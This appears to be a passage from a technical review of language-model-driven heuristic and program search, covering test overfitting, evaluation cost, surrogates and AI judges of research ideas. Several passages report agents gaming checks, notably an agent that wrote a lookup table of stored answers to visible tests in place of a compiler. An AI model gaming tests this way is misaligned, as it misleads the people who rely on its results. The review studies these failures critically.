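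Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

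One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code couldn't use columns that came from a join. In a more extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but discarded it in favor of the table.

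Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores, which is too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so an unfinished program that doesn't exploit the visible tests would also score lower on them. By their own classification, deliberate exploits were rare.

Even a large test collection can leave out a whole category of input. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, wrote a C compiler that passed an established collection of more than 900 test programs, but the collection checked only how the compiler handled valid programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler scored 97.8% on their visible tests but 83.3% on their hidden ones, where it lost points mainly by accepting invalid programs.

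### How well do the remedies work?

Scoring candidates on more varied instances sometimes helps them generalize. Cheng and colleagues tested this on scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable. Policies scored on only one pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads, and including varied patterns reduced the problem. In *SpecBench*, adding combined-feature tests to the visible set had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely moved on several others. More tests help only when the agent already has the ability to do the work but lacked a signal to do it.

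Retuning a discovered heuristic on a few extra instances may make it worse. Sim and colleagues used a standard tool to retune the ten thresholds in the first FunSearch rule on five new sequences from the original distribution. On sequences of 1,000 items, the excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is slightly worse than best-fit. Five sequences were probably too few to tune ten thresholds.

The amount of feedback matters too. On the same cloud task, Cheng and colleagues varied what the search saw after each evaluation:

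| Feedback to the search | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Full breakdown for every workload | 10.2% |

They attribute the drop in the last row to overfitting, which fits the bound above. But this result comes from a single task, and a long breakdown may also distract the model from what matters.

*Validation sets* are separate instances that people use to choose among the finalists. Like hidden tests, they become less reliable with repeated use. They also have to measure what the search is meant to improve. In Gallego's study, all nine programs that favoured the measured configurations still gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, but eight ran slower than the starting code. A validation set that checked only correctness would have passed all nine. Choosing values that a model can't guess also helps. Two of the held-out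 grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed special-case code because they are not powers of two.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend penalising long programs to discourage hard-coded answers, but the bin-packing rules show that relying on this is risky. The FunSearch rule that came last on every dataset is only about six lines long, while the one that came second has more than twenty. In *SpecBench*, the table of stored answers was less than half as long as the genuine compiler, so a length penalty would have favoured the table. It may be better to limit the number of adjustable constants, as Herrmann and Pallez did.

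Another approach is to look for difficult instances while searching for heuristics. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) periodically runs an ordinary evolutionary search, within a limited distance of the training instances, for the item sizes on which the current best heuristic does worst. It then adds these instances to the scoring set and rescores every heuristic.

Liu and colleagues trained heuristics on five Weibull sequences and tested them on 60 datasets from five other distributions. Average waste, measured against a lower bound, was 3.60% without the search for difficult instances and 1.95% with it. Best-fit, which needs no training, averaged about 2.10% on the same datasets, so most of the improvement brought the discovered heuristics level with it. Best-fit still had the lowest waste at three of the four bin capacities when sequences had 1,000 items.

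The result also depends on the distance limit set for the difficult instances. On sequences of 5,000 items with bins of 200, best-fit wasted 1.948%. Two of the four limits tested led to less waste than best-fit (1.671% and 1.930%), and two led to more (2.021% and 2.859%). The headline results use the limit that did best on these test sets, so they may slightly overstate performance. Two simplified versions of the search for difficult instances led to 3.98% and 5.96% waste, which was worse than omitting the search.

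Bin packing may be an unusually hard case for evolved heuristics, because best-fit is so strong. Liu and colleagues also tested evolved heuristics on scheduling jobs on ten machines. A heuristic evolved without any protection averaged 1.228 across five distributions of job times, where lower is better, compared with 1.356 for the best classical rule. Adding difficult instances improved the evolved result only to 1.227.

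The least expected remedy is to run the search on only small cases. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes produced programs that generalised better this way. This may be because large cases reward numerical fine-tuning, which reveals no pattern that carries over to other sizes. The first FunSearch rule also came from short sequences and worked better on long ones. But its 120-item sequences were only just long enough. Below about 90 items, the rule loses to best-fit, so there would have been no reason for a search to keep it.

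## What can be done when each evaluation is expensive?

Testing a heuristic on more instances makes its score more trustworthy, and so does repeating a noisy measurement, but both make each evaluation more expensive. A search that tries *N* candidates costs

N × (g + e),

where *g* is the cost of generating one candidate and *e* is the cost of evaluating it. At 20 minutes per evaluation, a million candidates, roughly FunSearch's scale, would take one processor about 38 years. A search that needs only 2,000 candidates can spend five hours on each and still use only 1.1 years of processor time.

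It is most useful to reduce whichever of the two costs is larger. ADRS's *LEVI*, a search framework from Berkeley, uses small language models for most edits and larger ones for less frequent changes of approach. Its developers report better results than other frameworks at a third to a seventh of the cost. That saving comes mainly from *g*. If each evaluation takes hours, a weaker model can raise the total cost, because the search spends hours testing each of its bad ideas. Liu and colleagues, who developed Janus, ran an ordinary program search with 70 evaluations on a simulated battery-charging problem. The final program improved on the starting one by 288% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by only 188% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

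When *e* is the larger cost, a search can either try fewer candidates or give most of them a cheaper test.

### Trying fewer candidates

A search needs fewer candidates if more of them are good, and feedback on earlier attempts can make a large difference. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, measured this on formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving physical properties such as conservation. The language model chose only the structure of each formula, for example its order of accuracy and its treatment of the boundaries. A solver then calculated the coefficients, and an independent verifier accepted or rejected the result. The 1,200 solver calls turned out as follows:

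| Source of the proposed structure | Solver calls | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with full measurements of earlier attempts | 120 | 55.0% |
| Language model, with a diverse archive of earlier attempts | 120 | 53.3% |
| Rules based on expert knowledge | 240 | 50.0% |
| Language model, with only the structures of earlier attempts | 120 | 26.7% |
| Machine-learned surrogate | 240 | 23.8% |
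| Language model, with no earlier attempts | 120 | 16.7% |
| Random choice | 240 | 13.3% |

When the language model was given no earlier attempts, the condition closest to plain repeated sampling, it did only slightly better than random choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With full feedback, the search needed about 1.8 solver calls per accepted formula, compared with 7.5 for random choice.

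The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because the study didn't use the same schedule of language models in every condition. Expert rules with no language model also did nearly as well. The best single formula came from the group that was given only structures, even though barely a quarter of its proposals passed. A high acceptance rate saves evaluations but doesn't guarantee a better best result.

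Other comparisons with repeated sampling are also mixed. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when its developers gave the model the same starting program every time, but Gideoni and colleagues' simple baselines matched it on four of nine problems.

Another way to save evaluations is to avoid near-duplicates, which take as many resources to test as new ideas but provide little information. *ShinkaEvolve* compares each new program with the stored ones before running it, and has the model generate another if it is too similar. It also favours high-scoring parents that have had few offspring, since a program with many offspring has probably yielded its easy improvements already. *ShinkaEvolve* reported a record packing of 26 circles after only about 150 candidates.

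In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ask the model for several different programs in one response. The model can see its earlier suggestions as it writes the next, and only 1.9% of the pairs the researchers compared were near-duplicates. The system starts with five programs per response. If three rounds in a row add nothing to an island's archive, it asks for two more programs per response, up to seven. If all three rounds add something, it asks for two fewer.

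Yang and colleagues compared this with OpenEvolve on eight tasks, using two language models. For the same number of evaluated programs, model calls cost 71% less on average, and the final score was better in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Most of that saving is again in *g*, because the model processes the long shared part of the prompt once instead of several times.

A test on one task with one model suggests that joint generation also improves the candidates themselves. On the uncertainty-principle problem, the researchers replaced each joint response with separate calls that used the same prompt, and evaluated about 800 programs either way. The average final result was 0.331 with joint responses and 0.347 with separate calls, where lower is better.

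Asking for more programs per response is less attractive when evaluations are the main expense. In Yang and colleagues' circle-packing runs with seven programs per response, the first program improved on its parent 9.1% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 32.7% of the time. Testing only the first program therefore takes an average of about 11 evaluations to find a response with an improvement, while testing all seven takes about 21. The full set is worth testing if model calls are expensive, but not if evaluations are, unless the extra programs bring larger improvements.

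### Training the model during the search

Most program searches leave the language model unchanged, so earlier results affect its proposals only through the prompt. *ThetaEvolve* and *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which found the autocorrelation bound of 1.50286, also update the model's weights during the search. The model then becomes more likely to propose candidates similar to those that scored well, even after those candidates leave the prompt.

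It isn't obvious which candidates the training should reward, because a program can be a useful parent even if it didn't score higher than its own parent. *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) therefore rewards a program only if the search keeps it, and gives a larger reward if the selection rules are likely to choose it as a parent. Calculating the reward requires no extra evaluations because it uses scores the search already has.

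The experiments compared six methods on four optimisation tasks, including bin packing and route planning, with seven runs per task and method. The new reward had the best average result on three tasks, but the 95% intervals for the difference between it and one alternative included zero on all four. That alternative, adapted from *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, gives extra weight to the highest scores.

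Training also may not help much when evaluations are very expensive, because it relies on scored candidates. A search limited to 50 evaluations provides little to train on.

### How far a small budget goes

Giving a search more time doesn't always help. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested three ways to scale up AI research agents: running one agent for longer, running several in parallel, and letting those agents share their progress. All three eventually stopped improving the results. The paper traces this to the growing history that each agent carries into every new proposal.

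In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave twelve language models only five edits each to improve programs that play games such as Othello and Connect 4. The models improved deliberately weak programs more consistently than competent ones. A few evaluations can be enough when the starting program has plenty of room for improvement.

The ten circle-packing records that cost $28 are a good example. The task was to fit a given number of circles of any size into a square and maximise the sum of their radii. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports gains of 2.4% to 5.4% over the previous records after 14 rounds with Claude Fable 5.1. But according to its log, the starting program, a fairly simple conventional optimiser, beat all ten records before the first paid call to the model. That program accounted for at least three quarters of the total gain. The first $4.96 spent on model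 calls produced nearly all the rest, and the last $22.76 raised the total by only about 0.03%.

The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, even though adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have given a total above 5.164. For 26 and 32 circles, the search matched or nearly matched the previous records but didn't beat them. The new records are valid, but they provide little evidence of how many candidates a search needs on a problem that people have already worked on seriously.

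Judging from the log, stopping the search after four consecutive rounds with almost no improvement would have halved the bill and lost about 0.01% of the total.

### Giving most candidates a cheaper test

In *staged evaluation*, every candidate takes a cheap test and only those that pass go on to the full one. If the cheap test costs e<sub>1</sub>, the full test costs e<sub>2</sub> and a share *p* of candidates pass, the average cost per candidate is

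e<sub>1</sub> + p·e<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose the cheap test takes one minute, the full test takes five hours, and 10% of candidates pass the cheap test and go on to the full one. Evaluation then takes an average of 31 minutes per candidate, instead of the 300 needed to run the full test on every candidate. Even if the cheap test wrongly rejects a fifth of the real improvements, so that the search needs 25% more candidates to find as many, the total evaluation time is still only about an eighth of what it would be without the cheap test.

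*PEAR* (Gong, 2026) tests candidate changes to an industrial search engine in four stages. The first replays recorded traffic, and the second runs the candidate on live traffic without affecting users. The third and fourth are a short online test and a longer one. A candidate advances only if it shows a statistically significant benefit, which guards against gains caused by a temporary change in traffic. In two final experiments, the resulting changes increased orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3%.

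A much more expensive example comes from processor design. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, searched for better prefetchers, the circuits that guess which data a processor will need next and load it early. They extended DuoDiscover, a Google framework in which AI agents develop solutions together with fast tests for them. Their version, DuoArchitect, has three stages:

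| Stage | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fast tests that the agents build themselves | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Shortened simulations on a computing cluster | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official test on all workloads | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

One official test uses about 3,000 core-hours, or four months on one processor core. Testing all 19,800 designs that way would have taken about 59 million core-hours. The 22 official tests took about 66,000 core-hours, and the cluster simulations took at most 133,000.

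The best design made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the standard prefetchers did. The gain was 3.5% for the winner of a 2026 prefetching competition and 3.9% for ArchAgent v2, an earlier AI search. The search for the new design had not used most of the workloads in the official test, and the design kept its lead on those.

Kon and colleagues also compared a DuoArchitect run with three agents working independently. After the same amount of computing, the DuoArchitect run had reached 6.4% on one part of the test, compared with 5.8% for the best independent agent. By the end, it had reached 6.3% overall, compared with 4.4% for the best independent agent. They credit a coordinating agent that abandoned stalled work and combined good ideas from different agents. They tested only one coordinated run, so luck may explain some of the gap.

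### What a shorter test leaves out

A faster test is useful only if it ranks candidates in nearly the same order as the full test. Kon and colleagues compared two ways of shortening their test by ranking eight published prefetchers, which form 28 pairs. Simulating fewer instructions from every workload preserved the order of 26 pairs. Using fewer workloads reversed about seven pairs and changed which prefetcher ranked first.

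The agents could shorten their own tests as much as they liked, and often went too far. The system later checked how often these tests had ordered two designs the same way as the cluster simulations:

| Workloads in the agent's test | Speed compared with the cluster simulations | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3.0× | 86% |
| 16–20 | 26× | 77% |
| 7–15 | 65× | 57% |
| 6 or fewer | 59× | 50% |

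The smallest tests were no better than chance. Kon and colleagues argue that bad fast tests "cannot hurt the run", because the search keeps a design only after the cluster has confirmed its score. That check keeps out bad designs, but a fast test can still throw out a good one. The agents could have avoided much of this risk by using the tests of 16 to 20 workloads, which were still 26 times as fast as the cluster.

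Some effects don't appear in a shortened test. When four processor cores share a cache, they compete for space, but this contention takes time to build up, so very short simulations predicted four-core performance poorly. ArchAgent v2 saved time by using only single-core tests until its last stage. Its design beat the competition winner on one core but was about 1.3% slower on four.

The agents also used their simulators to find where improvement was possible before designing anything. One agent tested whether the processor was losing time because other data kept pushing address-translation records out of its caches. It altered its private copy of the simulator so that these records always stayed in a chosen cache. Keeping them in the cache that all cores share gained almost nothing, but keeping them in each core's second-level cache gained 2.2–8.3% on some workloads. The agent then designed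 a realistic way to keep the records there, which raised the search score by 1.24%.

An agent that can rewrite its simulator could also make a bad design look good. To prevent this from affecting the search, the system takes only the prefetcher from each submission and tests it on a clean copy of the simulator.

### How much is a surrogate worth?

A surrogate goes further than a shortened test, because it predicts the score without running the real test at all. To see what that can save, suppose that the true quality *Q* of a random candidate and the surrogate's prediction *S* are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. A candidate with prediction *s* then has an expected quality of ρ*s*. If the search picks the candidate with the highest prediction out of *N*, its expected quality is

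E[Q] = ρκ<sub>N</sub>,

where κ<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws.

For 1,000 candidates, κ<sub>N</sub> is 3.24. With a correlation of 0.5, the candidate the surrogate ranks highest is about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. Choosing the best of ten candidates by true evaluation would give 1.54, and the best of twelve would give 1.63. So 1,000 predictions replace about a dozen real tests, which saves a lot of time if each test takes four days but little if it takes a minute.

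Surrogates are much more useful for choosing what to test. If the search runs the real test on the ten candidates the surrogate scores highest and keeps the best, the expected quality rises to about 2.7. Without a surrogate, even 100 real tests would give an expected quality of only 2.51.

These figures assume that the correlation stays at 0.5, but a search tends to lower it. Suppose that each prediction is the true quality plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.5 then means that the standard deviation of the errors is about 1.7 times that of the true quality. As the search discards bad candidates, the remaining ones become more alike in quality, but the errors don't shrink. If the standard deviation of the true quality halves, the correlation falls to 0.28.

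Selection also favours candidates that the surrogate overrates. In the same example, three quarters of the winner's predicted lead over the average candidate is error. A second measurement would show that a running time was fast only by chance, but repeating the query to a surrogate gives the same wrong prediction. If the search relies on that prediction, the overrated candidate becomes a parent.

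The candidates in the next generation are even less like the ones the surrogate was trained on. This happened with the fluorescent proteins, where nothing in the loop corrected the surrogate.

Simulated laboratories can have the same weakness. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on experiments based on published laboratory data. In some tasks, the agent can request only measurements already recorded. In others, a "digital twin" predicts the result of a new experiment, but the predictions are reliable only where its surrogate model had enough training data. Neither kind of task helps much in judging an idea very different from anything people have tried.

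### Evolving the surrogate along with the algorithms

Janus tries to prevent this by changing the surrogates during the search. Its language model writes the surrogates as programs, just as it writes the candidates, and the two develop together:

1. The language model writes new candidates, and a group of surrogates predicts their scores.
2. The system chooses a candidate for real evaluation. It favours high predictions, but also gives some weight to candidates that are unusual or hard to predict.
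3. Only candidates that pass the real evaluation can become parents or count as the best result.
4. The real results recalibrate the surrogates. The language model also writes new surrogates, and the system keeps those that are best at picking out the top candidates.

The third step matters most because it keeps an overrated candidate from misleading later generations, so the candidate wastes only one evaluation. The system also tracks how well each surrogate predicts different kinds of program, so it can use each one only where its predictions are reliable. It occasionally evaluates a candidate that no surrogate has ranked, in case all the surrogates are wrong about the same programs.

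Surrogates written by a language model can also include knowledge that would take many experiments to learn from data. Liu and colleagues tested this on a network in which many computers send data at once. Few packets get lost until the number of senders exceeds what the network can handle, and then losses rise sharply. Given only 12 simulations, a surrogate written by a language model located this threshold in new networks with an average error of half a step, where a step is the gap between one tested number of senders and the next. The best of five conventional surrogates was off by more than two steps on average.

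For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that had no surrogate. They counted the real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without a surrogate eventually achieved:

| Task | No surrogate | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
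| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59.1%, and Janus also ended with a better program on all five tasks. Each method had only three runs per task, so the individual figures are uncertain.

Evolving the surrogates accounted for part of the gain. Without it, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the optical task. The researchers also tested a conventional surrogate, which estimated each program's score from how similar its code was to that of programs with known scores. It did worse than using no surrogate on four of the five tasks, probably because programs with similar code can behave very differently.

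*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a related approach, in which one AI agent writes new scoring functions to guide the search for algorithms. This changes only how the experiments are scored. It can direct the search better, but each new scoring function is another proxy that may reward the wrong thing.

Janus saves evaluations by using the language model more. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real evaluation as the search without a surrogate. On the battery task, both methods needed roughly 600,000 tokens to reach the target, so Janus saved evaluations with almost no extra tokens. On the network task, Janus needed about 50% more tokens.

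The approach also depends on a capable model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus's average result over the battery run was worse than the ordinary search's, although its final result was better. The weaker model probably wrote less useful surrogates early on, when there were few real results to correct them.

All five "real" evaluators in the study were simulations. The one for battery charging simulates 30 cycles and predicts the battery's lifetime from them, so it is a surrogate for a test on a physical cell. At four days per test, with one test at a time, 32 evaluations on physical cells would take 128 days and 82 would take 328. The results would also vary from cell to cell, so Janus would have to learn its surrogates from noisier data than in these experiments.

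## Can a language model judge work that has no objective score?

Surrogates and shortened tests replace a real test that would take more resources to run. Some work has no such test, because no program can measure how interesting a new task is or how valuable a research idea is. A language model can at least judge a written description, and several search systems now use these judgments as scores.

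### Why a fixed objective can mislead

The idea of searching without an objective comes from open-endedness research, which looks for algorithms that keep producing new and more complex things. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that measuring progress towards a goal can lead a search away from it. To escape a woven finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers together, but a search that keeps only the highest scorers would discard that move because it looks like the opposite of progress.

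Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>k</sub>, drawn from the current population and an archive of past behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>).

Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of searching for neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. The harder maze has several dead ends near the goal. Rewarding closeness solved it in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as choosing parents at random (4 of 40), while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40.

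Novelty search still checked every robot against the goal to determine when to stop, but the check didn't influence which robots became parents.

Novelty search usually failed when the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel, because a distance formula can measure whether a behaviour is new but not whether the difference matters. Novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

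### A language model as a judge of interestingness

Twelve years later, Lehman and Stanley were part of a team that gave this decision to a language model. In *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), they trained agents on many tasks in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They started with *learning progress*, which favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are too easy or too hard, but not pointless ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood after learning to collect six.

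The judge was GPT-3. Its prompt contained a description of the game, some example judgements, the tasks the agent already did well, the tasks to rate, and the aim of learning as many "interestingly different" skills as possible. GPT-3 labelled each task interesting or boring, and the system multiplied the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001.

The researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed:

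| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and the judge | 14 | 82 |

With the judge, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because skills carried over between tasks. GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as perfect ones. But the boring tasks were easy to recognise, since most differed from an interesting task only by a number. The judge also worked on tasks that combined or renamed others, but judging those is still much easier than assessing a research idea.

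Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, did away with the fixed list of tasks. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model sees a few related tasks from an archive, including failures, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success.
3. A second judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the judge finds it uninteresting.
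4. An agent trains on the task, and the success check decides whether it has learned it.

The tasks were significantly less varied when the researchers removed both the second judge and the request for interesting tasks. Because they removed the two together, the experiment doesn't show how much the second judge contributed. In one run with training, the second judge rejected only one of 23 tasks. The study's measure of progress is also partly circular, since a task counts only if a language model rates it as interesting. The success check matched people's judgments only 72.7% of the time.

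### Tournaments, rubrics and automated reviewers

Judging research ideas often involves a tournament. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were not near-duplicates. Claude 3.5 then ranked ideas by comparing them two at a time. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the ranking as a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs ideas with similar win-loss records. With 200 ideas, five rounds take 500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 19,900.

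Other systems use a rubric, a list of qualities such as novelty and soundness that the judge scores separately. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) combines a rubric with comparison by having the judge pick a winner on each of five qualities. It uses comparison because earlier studies found that models agree with people more when comparing work than when scoring it.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a judge of finished papers as part of The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript. The judge writes five reviews of a paper based on a conference's guidelines, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

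On papers from 2025, too recent to be in the model's training data, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 66%. This is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment on different papers, but they made the opposite kind of error:

| Error | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that should be rejected | 52% | 17% |
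| Rejects a paper that should be accepted | 17% | 52% |

Leniency is a serious fault in a search, where most candidates are poor.

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. One scored high enough to get in. People had picked the three from a larger set of outputs, and the team thought none was good enough for the main conference.

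### How closely do judges agree with experts?

Human reviewers often disagree. *APRES* (2026) cites two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, 23% disagreement means each rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts.

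Reviewers agree even less about ideas, which have no results to examine. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* measured how well one half of the reviewers could predict which ideas the other half would rank in the top or bottom quarter. These predictions were right 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a similar measure, reviewers of finished conference papers reached 66% to 72%.

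Three studies from 2026 tested newer judges. *The Alien Space of Science* used ten pairs of AI-written research reports, each judged by five experts. *IdeaScientist* used 50 proposals scored by two experts, and *InsightPro* used 72 ideas scored by three.

| Study | Measure | Expert with expert | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* | top or bottom quarter | 56.1% | 53.3% (Claude 3.5) |
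| *The Alien Space of Science* | better of two reports | 58% | 68% (GPT-5.5) |
| *IdeaScientist* | correlation of scores | 0.56 | 0.51–0.59 (best three) |
| *InsightPro* | correlation of scores | 0.57 | 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The newer judges seem to have reached the human level, but the comparison in *IdeaScientist* flatters them. It correlates each model with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than one expert's scores. Suppose that each expert's score is a shared opinion plus an independent error. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third would correlate with their average at

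0.56 × √(2 / 1.56) ≈ 0.63,

so the best models did slightly worse than another expert would. A judge that knew the shared opinion exactly would reach about 0.85. Human disagreement does limit the agreement a judge can reach, but the limit is well above the agreement between two people.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, with less encouraging results. It collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-written hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. No prompted judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The judges rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The judges did better when they compared hypotheses directly, choosing correctly 53% to 61% of the time, but their verdicts could change when the researchers reworded the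 question without changing its meaning.

The prompted judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, were much weaker than the best models of 2026. Training also helped. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it agreed with the scientists more closely than reviewers agreed with one another. But the scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, so a model trained on their preferences may learn that bias.

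### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Agreeing with experts is of limited use if the experts can't tell which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested this on ideas from the 2024 study. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from a human expert or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from:

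| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards.

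Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. In six projects, the AI had proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. Selection may also have contributed, because the AI ideas came from the top of a large pool ranked by how good the proposals looked.

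All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with the models of 2026. The closest substitute is *Scientist World* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 30 ideas that one idea generator produced at three stages of its training. Average results improved with each stage, so training can improve how well ideas work in practice. But the 30 runs included no human ideas, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

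### What else influences a judge

Length may influence judges, but there is little evidence of this for research ideas. In the 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. A judge that favours long answers would favour the AI ideas, but the reported agreement figures don't separate length from quality. Judges can also weigh qualities wrongly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty.

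The evidence that judges favour AI-written work is clearer. Bao and colleagues had two models rate the novelty of hypotheses from AI and from the scientists. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support such a gap. Judges can also favour models from their own family, a separate bias that varies between judges. *IdeaScientist* found almost none of this bias in Qwen3.6-27B and more in Claude 4.8, so it used Qwen as its main judge.

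Adding more AI judges may not cancel these biases. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' biases vary from person to person, whereas models trained on similar data tend to share theirs. A trick that fools one AI reviewer is therefore more likely to fool the rest.

A search can turn a judge's mild bias into a serious one. Suppose a judge's score depends equally on an idea's substance and its polish. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 unrelated ideas favours both, but rewriting one idea 1,000 times and keeping the highest-scoring version will mostly improve the polish, because wording is easier to change than substance.

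Zhang and colleagues expected this to happen to OMNI's judge if someone trained a task generator to score well with it, and they suggested updating the judge with fresh human ratings, but they didn't test the prediction. Direct measurements of the decline are also scarce for research ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that revising proposals raised their ratings from several families of models, but does not claim that the finished research would be better. The fluorescent proteins are still the clearest warning, because their measured quality fell as the surrogate's predictions rose.

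### Letting the judge choose and a test decide

A weak judge can still be useful for choosing which candidates to test, as long as an exact test determines which ones are kept. Given 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good, a judge with the automated reviewer's error rates would accept about 8 of the good ones and 515 of the bad ones. Without a further test, 98% of the accepted candidates would be bad. If the judge is only the low-compute first stage of a staged evaluation, all 515 bad ones fail the exact test. The search then runs 523 exact tests to find about 8 good candidates, or 63 tests for each, compared with 100 without the judge.

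A judge trained to predict results could save more testing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time on ideas from published papers and 63.6% on unpublished ones, while o3, then a leading model, did no better than guessing. An accuracy of 63.6% is enough to improve the order in which a search tests its ideas, but far too low to settle whether an idea works.

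Novelty search and OMNI already divide the work this way. They use novelty or a language model's judgment to choose what to explore, and the maze or the game to determine success. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) relies on tests even more, since it runs the experiments and uses the results to guide the search for ideas. According to *Budgeted Subset Refinement*, this search can beat the baselines, but training the model on the results can make its ideas less diverse.

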